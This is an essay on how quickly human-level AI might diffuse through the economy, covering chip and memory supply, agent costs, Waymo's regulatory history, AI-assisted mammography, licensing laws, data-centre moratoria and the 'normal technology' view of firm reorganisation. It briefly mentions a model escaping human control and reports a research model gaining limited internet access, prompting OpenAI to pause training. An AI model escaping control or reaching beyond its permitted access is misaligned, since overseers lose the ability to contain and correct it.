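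The essay gives two reasons for not counting everybody else's chips. Rival companies would compete for them, and a government that built human-level AI might refuse to run it on machines it didn't control.

Byrnes, who expects a different kind of AI that might need only one gaming chip, objected that the developer would be limited to its own chips for perhaps only a few months. If its AI could replace skilled workers, the developer could earn revenue directly from rented chips and outbid every other customer for them. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whoever won. The model might also end up on other chips because somebody stole it or because it escaped human control.

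Another reader replied that customers must decide to spend the money before there is any revenue, and that cloud companies have contracts with their existing clients. The authors agreed that long-term contracts would tie up some chips. They expected the developer to gain access to more over time, but thought it unclear how fast.

Byrnes is probably right about where the chips would end up. His timeline of a few months seems optimistic if firms take years to reorganise, because a company bidding for chips would have to borrow the money until it had customers. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world's stock, so a company in its position could increase its AI workers roughly tenfold by renting all the other chips.

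A buyer of AI compute wouldn't have to deal with many sellers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Google and Meta build their own models and might prefer to keep their chips.

The developer might also use its chips for its own research instead of for customers, because compute limits AI research too. Dean expected the leading company to cut the share of its compute that serves outside customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% by late 2027. Such a company could have millions of AI workers, nearly all of them working on the next model.

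Ordinary computers may ease the shortage later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the abilities of the best models reached consumer hardware within a year. If that continued, people could run some human-level AI workers at home about a year after the first ones appeared in a data centre, though the finding concerned much weaker models.

### What an AI worker costs

Even with plenty of chips, a firm will replace a bookkeeper with AI only if the AI is cheaper or better. OpenAI's own use of AI gives some idea of the price. In October 2026, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI figures published in November and reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, as much as ten bookkeepers who each cost their employer $60,000 a year.

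But the researcher gets several AI workers for that money. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 for an agent's day. The true figure is probably higher, because $2,400 is a median and 5.7 is an average, and a few researchers spend far more than the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top of the range at $23,000 a day.

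A day of an agent's work is also still worth less than a day of a person's. The Rundown AI reports that the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If half of an agent's work were useless, each useful day would cost $840, not including the cost of having someone check the work.

If the average price were $10 per million tokens, $420 would buy 42 million tokens, or nearly 1,500 for every second of an eight-hour day. Many of those would be text the agent reads, which costs less to process than text it writes. Even so, today's agents appear to need much closer to 1,000 tokens a second than 10.

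OpenAI's list prices include more than the cost of running the chips. Epoch AI estimates that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model in late 2025, the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference compute. At that ratio, a day of agent work priced at $420 would cost about $280 to run.

Falling prices could change the comparison quickly. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price of a token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold, according to Epoch AI. If the price of an AI worker fell tenfold every two years, it would compare with the bookkeeper like this:

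| Years from now | AI worker, per day | Bookkeeper, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $420 | $240 |
| 1 | $133 | $240 |
| 2 | $42 | $240 |
| 3 | $13 | $240 |

The AI becomes cheaper than the bookkeeper after about six months. After two years, even the researcher's whole $2,400 of AI would cost no more than the bookkeeper. An AI that cost ten times as much at first would therefore arrive about two years later, which is a fairly short delay if other things take five or ten years.

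The table assumes that firms keep buying the same amount of the same ability, but in practice they have bought more. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so the bill had roughly quadrupled in about two months. This fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

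Other firms have had trouble paying for AI. ITPro reports that an index of prices fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. Yet Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and introduced spending caps, and Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks such as turning PDFs into slides.

Prices could also rise if human-level AI arrived suddenly. Suppose there were only enough chips for 5 million AI workers and firms wanted 100 million. Firms with the most valuable work would bid up the price of chips until the others stopped buying. AI might then do a lot of drug design and software engineering while bookkeepers kept their jobs, because firms would earn less by using chips for bookkeeping. As the supply of chips grew, AI would spread to less valuable work.

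### How fast the supply could grow

Whether chips would delay diffusion depends mainly on how many tokens each AI worker needs. Suppose the world has a billion knowledge workers, so that closing Alexander's diffusion gap means doing the work of 500 million people. About 167 million AI workers, a third as many, could do this by running around the clock.

Fifty million chips, a low estimate of today's stock, could run about 390 million workers at 10 tokens a second, even with the memory limits above, so there would be no shortage. At 1,000 tokens a second, they could run only about 15 million, an eleventh of what is needed. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, closing that gap would take two years. If the cost of a given ability also kept falling tenfold every two years, it would take about one year, or a little longer because better chips account for some of that fall. If research and other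 uses took two-thirds of the chips, closing the gap through chip growth alone would take three years.

This calculation depends on the stock of chips continuing to grow as it has, and memory may prevent that. Dean expected two parts of the supply chain to limit production up to 2027: high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. He expected each to grow about 1.65-fold a year.

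By late 2026, memory was scarce outside the AI industry too. The market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking up about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%.

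AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory, but only until they have it all. If they already bought half of the capacity, buying the rest would double their supply once, which is less than a year of growth at the recent rate. After that, the supply could grow only as fast as manufacturers built factories or found ways to make better use of each chip. The estimate of two years could easily become three or four years.

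At Dean's figure of about one kilowatt for each H100 in a data centre, 10 million chips also need 10 gigawatts of electricity. That is 20 watts per worker if the chips run 500 million AI workers, or two kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater, if they run 5 million. Local opposition to new data centres could make that power harder to get.

The shortage would be much worse in some countries than in others. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 could run a million AI workers, Horinger could run about 70,000 of the same kind. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity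 for the same work.

Dean projected that China would keep roughly 12% of the world's compute through 2027, though it has about a sixth of the world's people. Chinese firms could have a human-level model as good as any American one and still wait years longer for the chips to run enough copies of it.

### Robots for physical work

These AI workers could do physical work only by controlling machines, and the world has few machines that could do a plumber's or a nurse's job. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, including about 540,000 installed that year. Most are arms fixed in place that repeat a few movements.

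If manufacturers switched to general-purpose robots, starting at 540,000 a year and doubling output annually, they would pass a cumulative total of 100 million in the eighth year. Patel may be right that robotics today mainly lacks a good enough learner, but once that learner existed, everybody would want the hardware, and the main shortage could then be robots.

Alexander's gap concerns only knowledge work, so a shortage of robots wouldn't delay its closing. Even without a robot, AI could do part of a physical job by directing a person through a phone or headset. A beginner who showed a faulty drain to a good enough AI might manage a repair that now needs an experienced plumber.

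## Permission to deploy: driverless cars, hospitals and AI models

A hospital might have an AI that reads scans as well as its radiologists do, and enough chips to run it, but still have to employ the radiologists because the law requires a doctor to sign every report. In this scenario, human-level AI spreads slowly because somebody has the power to refuse it. Alexander thinks regulation explains most of the long gaps between what a technology can do and what people use it for.

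Some refusals are based on a real weakness in the AI and should end once that weakness is fixed. Others protect somebody's income or result from slow procedures, and these would delay even a perfect AI. The two kinds are often hard to tell apart.

### Who can refuse

Under prior approval, a product is illegal until a regulator agrees that it is safe. New medicines and California's driverless taxis both need such approval. The developer has to pay for the evidence before it has any customers. The approval may also cover only one version of the product, which is a problem for AI because developers update their models every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has eased this problem for medical devices by letting makers describe planned updates in the original application.

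Under liability law, a firm can use AI at once, but somebody must pay for any harm. Suppose an accountancy firm saves $5 million by using AI on 100,000 tax returns, or $50 each, and one return in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs the client $200,000. The ten mistakes cost $2 million, so the firm still gains $3 million. But if a court might triple the damages because no accountant had checked the returns, the mistakes could cost $6 million, more than the firm saved, and a cautious firm would keep its accountants. Insurers may also be wary, because every copy of a model can make the same mistake in the same week.

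Professional licensing reserves certain work for qualified people, such as doctors and lawyers, but it doesn't stop them from using AI. If a lawyer can check an AI's draft in a quarter of the time it would take to write it, one lawyer can do the work of four without any change in the law. Most jobs also don't require a licence. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly a fifth of employed Americans hold one, though the share is higher among professionals.

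Unions can write limits on automation into their contracts. The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. Local governments can refuse permission to build data centres, which leaves fewer chips for every use of AI. AI companies can keep a model to themselves or sell it only to customers they have vetted.

### Waymo's seventeen years

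Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began as a Google research project in 2009. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

The service then grew quickly until April 2025 and more slowly after that. Weekly rides rose 25-fold in 23 months, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, but only about doubled in the next 19 months. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving a little more than half a million rides a week. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* had suggested that weekly rides could reach a million by early 2026.

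In early 2026 Waymo's cars still accounted for less than 0.01% of the miles driven in the United States. They were covering over 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year.

Waymo has plenty of evidence that its cars are safe on city streets. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That means about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end crashes were only 48% lower, probably because a careful car can do little about the driver behind it.

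The human crash rate is an estimate. Waymo starts with crashes that the police recorded, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

IIHS independently reached a similar result. Its researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from several driverless car companies and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel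 empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. This could exaggerate the reduction in injury crashes, but not the 68% reduction in crashes worth reporting to the police.

Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo lost its permission to drive. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had tested on freeways for years before it began offering rides there to the public in November 2025. It paused those rides in May 2026 because its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. It issued a recall, which for a driverless car can be just a software update, and by the end of July it was preparing to return to freeways around San Francisco.

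The update didn't fix the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too.

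Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Before its cars can return to the freeway, Waymo has to show the department that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The department has set no date.

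### How much of the delay was politics

Most of the first eleven years probably went into making the cars good enough. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo has had to test each stage of its software on real roads, where practice happens in real time and a mistake can kill somebody.

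The freeway ban also looks like a response to something the cars couldn't do. They had failed at the same task in spring and again in autumn, after an update meant to fix the problem. Waymo's 82% figure doesn't count against the ban, because it covers only surface streets. Similarly, the federal road safety agency is investigating why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

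Politics matters more in places that have kept Waymo out altogether. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's absence from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. After pressure from groups including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers in other cities using the same software. Technical limits may still be part of the explanation, since New York and Boston have snowy winters and Waymo did not drive in snow when Second Thoughts wrote.

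Refusing permission can also lead to more injuries. If Waymo's figures carried over to a new city, 50 million driverless miles a year would mean about 155 fewer injury crashes than the same miles with human drivers. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by the Governors Highway Safety Association, the association's head complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers. But crash statistics don't cover everything that bothers residents. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on July 4 and cars that malfunctioned during a power cut drew public scrutiny in San Francisco.

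A lack of permission also doesn't explain why Waymo is so small in the cities that allow it. Waymo has had permission in Phoenix for six years, and people still do most of the driving there. Its 4,488 cars give half a million rides a week, or about 16 rides per car each day, so carrying many more passengers would take many more cars. An AI bookkeeper would not need a car, so once it had permission it could spread much faster than Waymo has.

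### Breast screening

AI has also become good at reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

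In a mammography trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and gave no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, January 2026). Interim results had shown that AI cut the reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's report on the trial.

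Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and should become rarer if AI helps to catch dangerous tumours early. The AI group had 12% fewer, at 1.55 per thousand women instead of 1.76. With about 53,000 women in each group, the difference is only about 11 cancers, which could easily be chance. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was no worse than two radiologists, and it did show this, but it is still uncertain whether AI support prevents interval cancers.

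The trial took nearly five years. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. They published the full results in January 2026, by which time the software they had tested was old. A more capable AI could have helped to recruit the women and analyse the results, but it couldn't have shortened the two-year wait.

Some clinics had started using AI long before the results came out. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women who had routine screening at 12 German sites from 2021 to 2023. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 without it. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Britain was more cautious,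 and in February 2025 its government announced a new trial with nearly 700,000 women.

In both Sweden and Germany, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. A hospital that wanted AI to read some of them alone would need new evidence, and probably another long trial.

Formal approval can be the shortest step in bringing medical AI into hospitals. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days on a device that closely resembles one already on the market, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. After that, a screening authority has to recommend the system, an insurer or government has to pay for it, and each hospital has to connect it to its scanners and check that it works on local patients. The local check is important because internal tests can mislead. Second Thoughts cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that appeared accurate in internal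 tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

### Laws that reserve work for people

American states are moving in opposite directions on AI in medicine. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids AI to provide therapy, though therapists may use it for paperwork. California bars health insurers from denying treatment as medically unnecessary based only on an AI's decision. Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions. Doctors check the first renewals for each class of drug, after which the AI renews prescriptions without a doctor.

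US states have long made it an offence to practise law without a licence. In 2023 the startup DoNotPay planned to have an AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after state bar officials warned its chief executive that he could be prosecuted. The Federal Trade Commission later ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000, partly because the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" was as good as a human one. So although the warnings look like lawyers protecting themselves from competition, there was also reason to doubt the product.

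These laws mostly restrict what companies may sell. A tenant can still paste her lease into a chatbot and ask whether her landlord may keep the deposit. If the answer is good enough, she won't hire a lawyer, and AI will have done legal work without a licence. Licensing is much more effective where a professional or an official has to accept the result. A pharmacist won't fill a prescription that a chatbot wrote, and a court won't let a chatbot represent a client.

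### When AI companies hold back

AI companies also delay the use of their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That year, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage such risks. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

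One approach is to sell two versions of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a single model with two names. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The restriction doesn't affect a bookkeeper, but a security researcher without access to Mythos may have to use something weaker. Restricted release therefore slows diffusion far more in a few fields than in the economy as a whole.

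OpenAI has gone further and paused its own work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI has since introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. These reviews could cause more delay than the pauses did, because they apply to every new model.

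The government is also involved, but so far it has no power to refuse permission to deploy. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

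An audit would delay deployment only if a company had to pass it before releasing a model. If every new model had to wait three months, the public would always be three months behind, but the delay wouldn't grow, because companies could keep developing the next model in the meantime. Three months is a small part of a diffusion gap of several years. A rule that stopped companies from training the next model until the last one had passed would cause a much longer delay, because the waits would add up with each generation.

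### Opposition to data centres

The fastest-growing form of refusal in the United States concerns data centres, the buildings that AI runs in. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that legislators introduced almost 400 new bills on data centres in the year to August 2026. Only 11% of bills in the 2026 sessions offered developers new or larger incentives, down from 32% in Bernard's previous count.

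In June, New York's legislature passed a bill to halt permits for large new data centres for one year (French (2026), *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July the governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide pause by executive order. Many residents and campaigners want her to sign the stricter bill too, which was on its way to her desk in early December (Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Lawmakers in Virginia proposed moratoriums in October. Washington State's governor backed tighter regulation in December, while environmental justice advocates there wanted a halt to construction (Sundberg (2026), *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

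Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to copy New York.

Unless the pauses spread much further, they would probably reduce the number of AI workers only modestly. If local opposition blocked a fifth of each year's new AI chips, and nobody installed them elsewhere, the world's stock would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The shortage of chips for AI workers that use 1,000 tokens a second would then last about two years and four months instead of two years. But a company that can't build in New York can try Texas or another country, so the delay would be shorter than that. A ban across the United States would have a much larger effect.

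### Whether competition wears the delays down

If a company restricts access to a dangerous model, others may soon have a model with the same abilities. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, one of the main fields in which companies restrict access, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. Vetting customers may therefore give defenders about half a year to fix their systems.

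Competition between firms can also undermine the law. Second Thoughts suggests that companies willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi regulations, could outcompete those that obey them. Ignoring the rules works best when a firm can become popular before anyone stops it. A chatbot that gives tax advice might do so, but a hospital that let an unapproved AI operate on patients could lose its licence after the first death.

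How strongly competition pushes states and countries to permit AI depends on whether the work can be done elsewhere. A driverless taxi in Phoenix takes no customers from a cab driver in New York, so New York can keep its ban for years without losing business to Arizona. But if one country let AI prepare company accounts unsupervised and another required an accountant for every page, multinational firms would have a strong reason to move the work. Politicians in the stricter country would then see the jobs leave despite the rule. The need for permission would probably delay AI least in bookkeeping, programming and design, and most in nursing, policing and teaching small children.

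Restrictions can spread as well. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report that AI advocates feared New York's moratorium would encourage Democrats elsewhere to add limits. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order did not apply. After a serious accident, politicians might compete to impose the strictest rules.

### Which delays better AI could shorten

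More capable AI would help most where regulators refuse permission because of a real fault. A car that recognised every construction zone would meet California's main objection, and the department would then only have to review the evidence. AI could also write applications, search crash reports and answer a regulator's questions overnight. IIHS's researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge each crash from its description, work that AI can speed up. If regulators also used AI, reviews that take months might take weeks.

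Money could remove some political opposition. Paying each of the 70,000 Massachusetts drivers $50,000 to accept driverless taxis would cost $3.5 billion. That is too much for one state's taxi market today, but it might look cheap if AI made the economy much richer. The drivers would have to trust that they would be paid, and some would refuse because they like their work or object to the technology.

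Other waits would be almost as long with a superhuman AI as with today's. Many legislatures meet for only part of the year, a union contract that runs to 2030 binds the employer until then, and court appeals can take years. Medical trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse. A very good simulation of the human body might eventually replace some trials, but regulators would first want to compare its predictions with what happened to real patients. For a slow disease, that comparison would take years.

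## Firms that must reorganise: AI as a normal technology

An insurer might have an AI that can settle claims, enough chips to run it and its regulator's approval, and still take years to put it to work. The insurer has to connect the AI to its old claims system, decide how large a payment it may approve, and work out what the complaints department will do once claims take minutes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that adjustments like these will determine how fast AI spreads. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades.

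*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) places its expectations for AI's effect on work towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The argument is also meant to apply to AI far more advanced than today's, so fast progress in models doesn't count against it.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, as Second Thoughts explains. An invention is a new method or ability, such as the language model. An innovation is a product that uses the invention, such as a code editor with a model built in, an example from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference. Adoption means that people and firms start using the product. Diffusion comes afterwards, when firms change their procedures and departments to suit the product and governments change the law.

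People working on the early stages need to learn from the later ones. Suppose a start-up sells an AI that settles dental claims. Nobody finds out until insurers adopt it that dentists word their notes differently when they know a machine will read them. The start-up changes the product, and perhaps asks its AI supplier for a model that is better at spotting contradictions. The insurers then have to test the new version, and the testing turns up new problems.

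If each round takes six months in the lab and eighteen months in insurers' offices, five rounds take ten years. An AI that did all the lab work instantly would only cut this to seven and a half years. The start-up would need far fewer rounds or much shorter trials to get down to a year.

The trials matter because lab tests are a poor guide to how useful an AI will be. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam rewards remembering the law, which language models are good at, and covers little of lawyers' daily work. They make a similar complaint about programming benchmarks. A firm learns how often an AI fails at the firm's work mainly by using it.

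### Limits outside the model

A better model could pass more of these trials. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so improving its design won't remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious and better technology has existed for decades.

They also say that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that weren't causing delays, because earlier software has already made those parts fast. Suppose a mortgage takes 40 days, and the lender's staff spend four of them on paperwork. The other 36 are spent waiting for a valuation, a property search and the seller. An AI that did the paperwork in an hour would cut the total to about 36 days.

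The economist Ben Jones and co-authors have estimated how much this kind of bottleneck would matter in science, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). If AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or four-fold in chemistry and biology. The simplest assumption is that every project needs a fixed mix of physical and non-physical work, and that AI makes the non-physical work instantaneous. Physical work would then be about 7% of the total in computer science and between a quarter and a third in chemistry. Even a three-fold rise in output would be an enormous gain, despite the bottleneck.

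Another of their examples is law, where both sides in a dispute may use AI to write more and longer documents, leaving neither better off. This is a good reason to expect small benefits, but not little use. AI could do half of all legal work, and help to close Alexander's diffusion gap, without making lawsuits quicker or fairer.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because there are limits on what anyone can know. This prediction now looks doubtful. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), the ten best AI forecasters statistically tied with a team of ten professionals,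 whereas in spring 2025 they had been far behind. The argument about firms doesn't depend on this prediction, however, because a hospital may be slow to reorganise even around an excellent AI forecaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor have repeated their main claim throughout 2026, with one change. In May, they again predicted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would affect jobs slowly because it takes time to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts improving itself. This is a weaker claim than the one in the 2025 essay, which applied its argument to self-improving AI as well. He still denied that any achievement in a lab would suddenly put everybody out of work.

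In November, Kapoor and Narayanan founded STABL, a non-profit research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani. It will study AI self-improvement and the bottlenecks that come after it. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in AI's abilities will.

### Electric motors, steam engines and computers

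The best-known evidence for slow reorganisation comes from American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand close to it and the building had to be compact and strong. *If AI is Electricity, History Says Bold Rethinking Is A Competitive Advantage* (2025) describes such factories as dark and dense.

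Factory owners could replace the steam engine with one big electric motor and change nothing else, but that saved only a little fuel. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build on one floor with plenty of windows, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory was still profitable had little reason to build one.

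The economic historian Paul David measured the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work. Motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and it tended to rise more in industries that had installed more motors.

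Steam had been slower still. The historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that steam's gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small part of the economy. Computers seemed to be repeating the pattern when David wrote. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade.

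| Technology | Start | Large effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Productivity gains after 1830 | 60 years |
| Electricity in factories | First power stations, about 1882 | Half of factory power, about 1920 | 40 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | Faster productivity growth, 1995 | 14 years |

The apparent trend here, which would suggest about five years for AI, depends on when we start counting. If we count from 1951, when the first American commercial computer went into service, computers took 44 years, slightly longer than electricity.

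The start matters for electricity too. Motors took nearly half of the 40 years to reach 5% of factory power, while engineers were still improving them and power was expensive. The rise from 5% to 50% took about 20 years, so the ratio of electric to other power grew by about 16% a year. Among American workers, the ratio of AI users to non-users has been growing about twice as fast. This comparison favours AI, because a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, whereas David's figures measure how much of the work motors did.

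Human-level AI could also save firms a larger share of their costs than electric motors did. Power was only a few per cent of a typical factory's costs, so replacing the engine with a motor saved little until the owner rearranged the rest of the factory. Wages are often more than half of an office's costs. An AI that could answer the same emails and use the same software as the person it replaced would save a lot of money from the first day, even if nothing else in the office changed. I therefore expect firms to adopt human-level AI sooner than factory owners adopted motors.

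### Paying first and gaining later

Reorganising costs money before it saves any. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how this affects productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose an insurer's 100 employees settle 100,000 claims a year. For two years, ten of them stop settling claims to write new procedures, test an AI and train their colleagues. The others then gradually learn to work with it.

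| Year | Claims settled | Running total compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | −10,000 |
| 2 | 90,000 | −20,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | −20,000 |
| 4 | 110,000 | −10,000 |
| 5 | 120,000 | +10,000 |
| 6 | 120,000 | +30,000 |

Claims per employee dip and then climb past their starting point, so the graph looks a bit like the letter J. The insurer doesn't come out ahead until halfway through the fifth year, so a manager who judged the project after two years would cancel it.

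The dip is partly a measurement error. The ten employees were making something valuable, but national statistics don't count new procedures as output the way they count a new machine. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such hidden investments in computers and software would have put American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

The J-curve makes disappointing productivity figures hard to interpret, because they could mean that AI isn't much use or that firms are still preparing to use it. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had noticed no effect on productivity over three years. A firm in the middle of a costly reorganisation should have noticed a fall, so most of these firms have probably not started reorganising.

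Human-level AI could make the dip shallower by doing some of the preparation. If it did the work of six of the insurer's ten reorganisers, claims would fall to 96,000 instead of 90,000. It could write the new procedures in an afternoon, but the employees would still have to learn them, and the managers who stood to lose their departments would still have to agree.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

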